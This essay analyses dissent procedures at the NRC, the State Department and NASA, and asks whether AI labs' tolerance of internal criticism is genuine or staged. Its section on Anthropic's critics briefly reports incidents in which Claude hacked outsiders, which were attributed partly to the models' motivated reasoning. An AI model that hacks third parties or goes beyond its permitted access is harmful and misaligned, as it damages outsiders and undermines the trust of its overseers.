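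The NRC also surveyed people who had filed objections, and many believed that they had suffered for it. The agency blacked out the figures, arguing that it had surveyed so few people that readers might identify them. Lochbaum obtained the page on differing opinions. It suggests that about nine people replied in 2013 and possibly only one in 2016, when every respondent reported a negative consequence. That is too few replies to show how common retaliation was.

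In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings right after filing a non-concurrence, but couldn't show that the filings were the reason. The study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, but noted that employees who fear reprisal may also be afraid to report it. Outsiders face the same problem when an AI lab's hotline receives few reports, since a low number may not mean that reprisal is rare.

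Lochbaum concluded that the NRC tolerated more fear among its own staff than it would accept at a nuclear plant. In its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the NRC replied that the study was "not a consensus product", but it agreed to act on seven of the nine recommendations. By 2023 the agency had a policy for handling retaliation complaints, which the study had found missing.

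In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's survey (2020), which 76% of staff completed, scores were lower than in 2015 on every comparable subject. Ratings of the dissent procedures were among those that fell least. But senior and middle managers rated the procedures far above the agency average, while staff who didn't supervise anyone rated them significantly below it. An outsider who asks a lab's leaders whether staff feel free to object will probably get an overly positive answer.

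*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, collected more than 400 concerns about the agency's dissent procedures. Staff who filed objections worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases worried mostly about how much staff time the process took. Interviewees largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason, but it means outsiders can't infer from a procedure's existence that dissent has any influence.

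All of these surveys covered only the NRC's own staff. Nobody seems to have measured whether outsiders, including people who live near reactors, trust the agency's safety claims more because staff can dissent. Lochbaum, who was unusually well informed, used the NRC's own study as evidence against the agency.

Outsiders find the records useful. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, questioned the NRC about its rewrite of 47 regulations. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing opinion on the changes, and for management's responses. They could request these documents without a leak because they knew the procedures produce them.

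### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In November 1970, more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. It leaked, and President Richard Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the State Department fire them, but they kept their jobs. The department was already planning reforms, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement, according to Berndt and Holzer in *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

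The State Department's first detailed instructions on dissent told staff to keep it in-house but didn't oblige anyone to act on it. The chair of a group of younger officers objected, and when the department formally created the Dissent Channel in April 1972, it made the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff responsible for responding. The planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and give a substantive reply within 30 to 60, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). No independent panel reviews the messages, and the office that replies works for the Secretary, whose policy is often the one in dispute.

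The State Department doesn't publish Dissent Channel messages, though in 2018 it declassified many of the older ones, all now at least 35 years old. Staff sent nearly nine messages a year on average between 1972 and 2017, and the department had 404 in its retired files by late 2023.

The Congressional Research Service looked at the few dissent messages that are public and concluded that dissent may rarely affect foreign policy. Berndt and Holzer disagree, arguing that messages have prompted policy reviews and changed timetables. Holzer used to oversee the channel and has presumably read many more messages than the public has. But both writers worked for the department, and their recent examples are still classified. The public messages may also be unrepresentative, because people are most likely to leak dissent about the biggest controversies, on which a president is least likely to give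 way.

Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, sent what many people call the first Dissent Channel message in April 1971, before the channel officially existed. He and his staff condemned their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The policy didn't change, and the Nixon administration recalled Blood.

#### The travel ban and the Kabul cable

On 27 January 2017, President Donald Trump barred most travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. A draft dissent message leaked within days, while diplomats were still collecting signatures. About 1,000 eventually signed. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". The administration narrowed the ban only after courts had blocked it, so the dissent probably had little effect.

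The leak showed outsiders how widespread the disagreement was. Like the leaks to Mills, it earned the institution no credit for openness. The press secretary's remark also undermined the department's promise that people could dissent without penalty.

On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August, and urging a faster evacuation. The Wall Street Journal revealed the cable on 19 August, four days after the Taliban took the city. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said he had read and answered it, and that the department was already doing some of what it recommended.

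The withdrawal went ahead as planned. The day after the cable, the administration announced flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces, and the first landed in the United States on 30 July. But to announce the flights that soon, the administration must have been preparing them before the cable arrived, so it is hard to tell whether the dissenters sped anything up. They were right about the danger, and if anything it came sooner than they expected.

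A House committee demanded the cable in 2023. The department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters, but eventually let committee members read a redacted version. Berndt and Holzer similarly argue that confidentiality makes staff more candid. They may be right, but it also prevents outsiders from using the channel to judge what the department tells them. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group POGO, recalls that top diplomats and officers told government interviewers they had profound doubts about the Afghan war. The public learned of those doubts only when The Washington Post published the interviews in 2019.

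As with the NRC, nobody seems to have measured whether the Dissent Channel makes the public trust the State Department more. It probably doesn't, since most people hear of the channel only when a message leaks.

### NASA before and after two disasters

In a call with NASA on the evening before the shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching. They feared the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold, and recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete, since seals had also leaked on a much warmer day.

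Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers approved the launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

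A presidential commission found that those officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Thiokol sidelined McDonald and another engineer, Roger Boisjoly, after they testified. Members of Congress protested, and McDonald went on to lead the redesign of the boosters.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage in orbit, but managers dropped their requests, partly because nobody had made them through the proper channels. Rodney Rocha, an engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

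The board that investigated the accident observed that the engineers had been asked to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal. Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, as it often is for AI, because that side will then usually lose.

NASA responded by separating technical authority from the managers responsible for a project's cost and schedule. It also wrote a formal dissent process into its project rules. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it or ask for a formal review. In a review, both sides jointly write down the facts, their positions and their reasons, and take the disagreement to the next level of management. The dissenter receives a written decision and can appeal it one level at a time, up to NASA's administrator. The documents go into the project's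 records, but NASA doesn't have to publish them.

The separate authorities had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they thought some of its foam needed a redesign. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained why. One of his reasons was that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two men accepted this reasoning and didn't appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

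The safe return hardly shows that the objectors were wrong, since a shuttle with a 1% chance of disaster would return safely 99 times out of 100. But outsiders knew who had objected, who had overruled them and on what grounds. For Challenger and Columbia, they had learned this only from investigations after people had died.

No one knows whether any of this made the public trust NASA's safety claims more. According to Harrison, NASA measures how well its dissent process works only through questions in its staff surveys. NASA is also popular for reasons unrelated to how it treats dissenters.

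### What made dissent matter

| Procedure | Who must answer | Who settles the dispute | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Managers responsible for the draft | The same managers | The file, if managers release it |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | The head of the responsible office | The same person, advised by a panel; a more senior official on appeal | The file, if management releases it, and gaps in the numbering |
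| Dissent Channel | The Policy Planning Staff | The department's leaders | Leaks, and some messages after decades |
| NASA formal dissent | The next level of management | Successive levels, up to the administrator | Whatever NASA releases |

A duty to answer objections prevents managers from ignoring them, as NASA's managers could with requests for pictures of Columbia's wing. It also requires someone to give reasons that others can examine later. But the Dissent Channel suggests that such a duty achieves little by itself, because the people defending a policy can reply politely and carry on.

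An arbiter from outside the dissenter's chain of command helps because the immediate managers usually bear the consequences of any delay. Thiokol's managers had an impatient customer. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety could object to Discovery's launch more easily because neither was responsible for the shuttle's schedule. At the NRC, the panel is mostly independent, but the decision-maker usually isn't.

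A public record lets outsiders check whether the institution took the objection seriously. It may also help inside the institution. Harrison reports that staff survey results at the Food and Drug Administration improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible. Publication exposes the dissenter, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can remove a name from the public version.

The evidence for all three features comes from a few institutions and well-known cases, and nobody has compared similar agencies with and without these features. The evidence for an outside arbiter is probably the strongest, because in both shuttle disasters the objections stalled with people responsible for the schedule.

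### Why AI labs are different

An AI lab judges the safety of its own product, so it has more in common with a company that runs a nuclear plant than with the NRC, which judges other companies' reactors and loses no sales by being strict. When a plant's workers are afraid to raise safety concerns, the NRC can make the company fix the problem. No American agency has a comparable role at AI labs. The House Democrats who questioned OpenAI about its three dismissals could not compel answers on their own. In Europe, the AI Office can request information from developers, but a lab's staff can't appeal to it against a decision to release a model.

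Labs are also private companies, so nobody can use freedom of information law to request an internal objection from Anthropic or OpenAI, and most of their American staff lack a civil servant's protection against dismissal. A lab can claim, often correctly, that almost any technical document contains trade secrets.

Competition makes slow procedures hard to sustain. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so a differing opinion that took the full 11 months at the NRC would outlast at least one report, and perhaps the model it concerned. A lab would need to settle an objection within weeks, before the release. The NRC is also under pressure to spend less time on minor cases, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that it continue to match its response to an issue's safety significance. That is sensible if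 someone other than the manager under criticism judges the significance.

Labs can also cite competition in response to nearly every objection. Griffin could have delayed Discovery without worrying that a less careful rival would launch first. A lab's chief executive can concede that a dissenter is right about the risk and still argue that waiting would make things worse, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause. An arbiter would therefore have to rule on the competition between labs as well as on the model, and engineers have no special expertise in judging competition.

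Anthropic's policy doesn't require a reply to each objection that staff make to a draft risk report, or a public record of those objections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could arbitrate, but it would need to hear of objections before executives decide, and it normally doesn't. Anthropic could adopt the NRC's numbering without revealing secrets by stating in each risk report how many formal objections staff filed, how many received a written answer and how many went to the trust.

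## How dissent can be staged, and whether audiences can tell

A lab could number every staff objection and answer each one in writing without taking any of them seriously. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many procedures because society expects them to, and that this earns them legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work.

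Following these procedures strictly can get in the way of the real work, so organisations tend to separate the two, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They keep goals vague, make data on results hard to find and treat inspection as a formality. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. Similarly, a lab could let staff file as many objections as they like and keep no record of whether any of them affected a release.

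Decoupling is most likely when outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, and a court can rule that it is defective, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a bad graduate. An AI lab's safety claims are closer to the school's case, because outsiders can't easily check them.

Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith, and that their good faith keeps the organisation running. A dissent procedure could therefore become a formality even if the managers who run it and the staff who use it are all sincere.

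The article proposes a theory without testing it, and the theory only partly fits AI labs. It predicts that such organisations will avoid inspection, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators restricted access. The labs have not published figures on how staff use their reporting channels, which is consistent with the theory.

### Five cheap ways to look open

A lab could probably stage dissent most easily by tolerating broad warnings but not specific disclosures. A warning that AI could kill everyone reveals nothing about the lab's own conduct and applies equally to its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Jacob Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples when he resigned from Anthropic. She quotes another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, as saying that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information".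 She also suggests that his vagueness might make it easier for others to speak, since they would feel less pressure to prove everything.

Suppose an honest lab would tolerate a broad warning from an employee 95% of the time, and a lab with something to hide would do so 90% of the time. An outsider who initially thought both kinds of lab equally likely would be only 51% confident that a lab was honest after seeing it tolerate such a warning. If the two labs would tolerate a specific disclosure 60% and 10% of the time, respectively, seeing one tolerated would raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to 86%.

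Outsiders can check for staged dissent by watching how a lab treats an employee who reveals something embarrassing but commercially worthless, such as that the lab skipped a test it had promised to run. The information should be commercially worthless because any company might dismiss someone who published details of its training methods. If the lab punishes the person who mentions the skipped test but not the colleagues who predict extinction, it is probably protecting its reputation.

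A lab can also let only safe or irreplaceable people speak. Lichtenberg names Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as three Anthropic employees who backed Coxon. All three are safety researchers, so people more or less expect them to warn about AI. Outsiders could list a lab's public critics by job and seniority. If the list never includes junior testers or contractors, the lab may tolerate criticism only from its most valued employees. This is more likely if an anonymous survey finds the same worries among junior staff.

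Publishing only minor criticisms is harder to detect, because outsiders can't see what the lab left out. They can best check after something has gone wrong, by asking whether staff had raised the problem beforehand and whether the lab had published their objection. For example, the public learned only after the Hugging Face hack that two OpenAI employees had warned about monitoring. One such case could be an oversight, but several would suggest that the lab was choosing which objections to publish.

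Labs can appoint official critics who have no power. Outsiders should ask what these critics can stop and whether they have ever done so. A team that has never delayed a release might work at a careful lab, so it also helps to know what smaller changes it has won and whether it got the documents it asked for. If a lab gives its critics less access after a harsh review, it probably never wanted them to find much.

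Finally, a lab can hear the dissent and then do what it was going to do anyway. The dates can reveal this. If a lab has promised customers a model on 1 June and asks for objections on 30 May, it can't have planned to act on a serious one.

Without such dates, a single rejected objection shows very little. From 1587 until 1983, when it abolished the traditional post, the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. It later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, reports that the Church listened to Hitchens and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he improved the decision by making people look harder at the evidence. Even if he did, outsiders would have seen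 the same result if the Church had ignored him.

A long run of rejections is more informative. If a fair process would uphold one objection in ten, it would reject 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Outsiders could do this calculation if labs published the counts.

### Is talk of catastrophe marketing?

Many critics of the industry don't regard insiders' warnings of catastrophe as dissent. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls them a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it.

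Seymour asks why a senior employee like Hubinger would make an "officially sanctioned, even approved" statement that AI might wipe out humanity. He answers that such warnings make the insiders' work look supremely important and justify enormous investment, on the grounds that less conscientious people will otherwise build the technology. But Anthropic's tolerance of Hubinger's post doesn't show that the company approved it beforehand.

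The marketing charge is more convincing when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". The companies need investors to believe that they are building the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilisation could presumably also do routine office work. He points out that an open letter called for a pause on similar grounds in March 2023, before investors put hundreds of billions of dollars more into AI.

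A lab could stage dissent without asking anyone to exaggerate. Suppose some of its staff sincerely fear extinction, while others think the company oversells its products or skips safety tests. If the lab lets the first group speak and discourages the second, outsiders will hear only honest warnings that make the product sound powerful.

One reply is that the fear existed before the products did. Seymour himself doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and he notes that similar fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015. So marketing can't explain where the belief came from, though it might explain why companies tolerate it.

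Another reply is that people have given up money to issue these warnings. Forlini thinks Coxon's loss of his Anthropic shares protects him from the accusation that he stood to make millions from the company's stock market listing. But Coxon would have lost those shares even if he had left quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo is a better example, because he risked vested OpenAI shares to stay free to speak. Serazio's argument still applies to both men, because a warning can help a company raise money whatever the speaker gave up.

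The warnings also expose the industry to regulation. According to Lichtenberg, within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development.

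The best reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing is probably that few companies would choose an advertisement that made legislators want to ban the product. But the strength of this reply depends on which laws result. A pause would cost the leading labs a great deal, while an expensive licensing system might protect them from smaller competitors. The warnings could also give investors grounds to sue if a company told them something more reassuring, although a prominent warning in its official filings would reduce that risk.

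Some people reply that frightening the public is bad for business because it destroys trust. Many people are already hostile, and warnings could add to that. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

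But these polls are weak evidence about insiders' warnings. Opinion on data centres turned in February and March, about half a year before Coxon resigned, and people worried about their electricity bills might still believe what a lab writes in a system card. A more useful survey would show an insider's warning to a random half of respondents, then ask all of them how much they trust the lab and how powerful they think its models are. The warning might well make people trust the lab less but think its models are more powerful. Voters and investors could also react differently, since a warning that makes voters want a ban may still persuade investors that the technology is valuable.

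Because talk of extinction may be marketing, labs deserve very little credit for tolerating it. But that is a poor reason to dismiss the talk itself, since a true warning can help sales as much as a false one.

### Do Anthropic's internal critics lend cover to its leaders?

Some of Anthropic's critics think the company looks safer than it is because its culture lets senior staff publicly endorse a warning like Coxon's. In their view, recruits and outsiders trust Anthropic because worried, candid people work there, even though its leaders behave much like those of any other lab.

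These critics point out that early investors left conversations with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believing the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. CSET's 2023 report had praised Anthropic for this kind of restraint. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic itself said advanced the frontier. Some employees have said that holding back was never an explicit commitment.

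In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed more recent conduct that he thought fitted badly with Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the list, which includes:

- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power;
- the end of the company's implied promise to pause on its own;
- a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state AI law;
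- a letter to Congress that blamed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders on "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, and which Anthropic later walked back.

Amodei replied publicly and at length. He regarded the computing deals as ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He then listed actions that had lost the company money or political support over the past year, including backing SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, blocking biological misuse very aggressively, delaying the model Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Pentagon. In his view, these "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list.

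Mowshowitz agrees that these acts were sacrifices and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, though he believes that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. The list is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. It is much weaker evidence that they listen to their staff, because they might have done all of these things without staff input.

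Outsiders can test whether internal critics merely lend cover by looking for decisions on which staff and leaders disagreed and the staff won. The letter to Congress would be a good place to start. It blamed misconfiguration for two incidents that Anthropic elsewhere blamed partly on its models' motivated reasoning, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the alignment researchers saw the letter in advance and objected, their objections evidently didn't stop it. If their complaints later led the company to walk it back, they have some influence. If nobody showed them the letter, outsiders can infer little from their presence at Anthropic about what the company says to Congress.

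Critics may still have good reasons to stay at a lab. A lab that relies on their reputation has a reason to keep them reasonably happy, and they can see things that outsiders can't. But outsiders who hear that a worried researcher works at a lab should ask what that researcher has managed to change before they trust the lab more.

### Experiments on sincere and assigned dissent

Psychologists have compared people who seem to mean their dissent with people asked to argue the same case. Nemeth describes a first experiment, begun in 1998, in which groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The computer then showed some of them arguments for a much larger sum, supposedly from another group member. It presented these either as that person's real opinion or as the work of a devil's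 advocate appointed by the experimenter.

The arguments were the same in both cases. People who thought the dissent was sincere came up with more thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and the participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

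| What the group knew about the dissenter | Effect on the solutions |
|---|---|
| Sincere, and nobody had assigned the role | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown | No significant difference |
| Devil's advocate who really held the opposite opinion | No significant difference |
| Devil's advocate who really believed the assigned position | No significant difference |

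The last row is the most surprising, because everyone in the group knew that this person believed the argument, yet assigning them the role still removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone in a role differently because they can't hope to change that person's mind, and because playing a role takes less courage than dissenting.

Labs that appoint official critics may have the same problem. Colleagues could dismiss even a sincere objection from Anthropic's Stress-Testing team as the team doing its job. But a reviewer with months to examine evidence can do more than repeat a script, and official critics can be useful. In another experiment, groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. An assigned devil's advocate made the groups less likely to escalate their commitment to a choice, at least when members started with different preferences.

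These experiments measured how dissent affects the group that hears it, not whether it makes outsiders trust the group more. They are still relevant to staging because the "sincere" dissent in them was fake. In the first experiment the computer supplied the dissenter's arguments, and in the second an accomplice typed them from a script. Participants had no way to know this and responded as if a real person had disagreed with them. Their response depended on whether they believed the dissent was sincere, so a lab that stages dissent well could expect people to respond to it the same way.

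### Why admitting a weakness is worth faking

People also tend to trust speakers who argue against their own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* describes a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and colleagues in which a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. A lab employee or chief executive who calls for tighter control of AI benefits from the same effect.

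Advertisers have long imitated speakers with nothing to gain. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes how advertising agencies pay writers to pose online as delighted customers, and the writers add deliberate typing errors to seem like ordinary people. A few harmless objections in a system card could similarly make a lab's safety claims seem less self-interested.

Researchers have studied messages that admit a weakness much more thoroughly. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies, which had 20,111 participants between them according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, an article on a popular psychology site. The studies compared one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned opposing arguments. O'Keefe's results, as set out in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), depended on whether the message answered those arguments:

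| Message | Studies | Correlation with persuasion, compared with a one-sided message |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions opposing arguments and rebuts them | 42 | +0.08 |
| Mentions opposing arguments without rebutting them | 65 | −0.05 |

Both effects are small. If half of all readers across both versions accepted the message, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% accepted the version with a rebuttal and 46% accepted the one-sided version. When the message raised opposing arguments without answering them, about 47.5% would accept it, compared with 52.5% for the one-sided version.

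A lab that prints its staff's objections next to confident replies can therefore expect to persuade slightly more people than one that prints no objections. Outsiders have good reason to want a lab to answer each objection, but the answers are also what make printed criticism useful for public relations. A lab that prints a serious objection and admits it has no answer probably persuades fewer people, which makes the admission better evidence of honesty, as long as the objection really is serious.

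Advertising research has found more favorable effects. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that consumers regard advertisers who admit a weakness as more credible, and other work in the field links such advertisements to better opinions of the brand and stronger intentions to buy. This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Keefe, because readers can think a speaker more honest for mentioning a flaw and still be put off by the flaw. Advertisers also choose which flaws to mention, and presumably pick ones that customers don't much mind.

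But no lab could count on these effects. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to mention the other side. The typical correlation was only about 0.10, and results varied so much that the option that worked better on average could easily do worse in the next study. O'Keefe and Hoeken left out Eisend's analysis because it included several results from the same participants, which can make evidence look more plentiful than it is. Research on "stealing thunder" (revealing bad news about yourself before someone else does) has also produced inconsistent results, according to a thesis by Kotowski.

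Most of this research is about advertisements and short persuasive messages, so it can't show how much a lab gains by publishing a critical review. It does show that audiences often reward a speaker, at least a little, for admitting a weakness, without knowing whether the speaker is hiding a worse one. A speaker can therefore benefit from faking such an admission. Participants in these experiments typically read a message once and gave their opinion, but outsiders watching an AI lab can wait a year and find out whether the lab fixed the flaw and whether the critic still works there.
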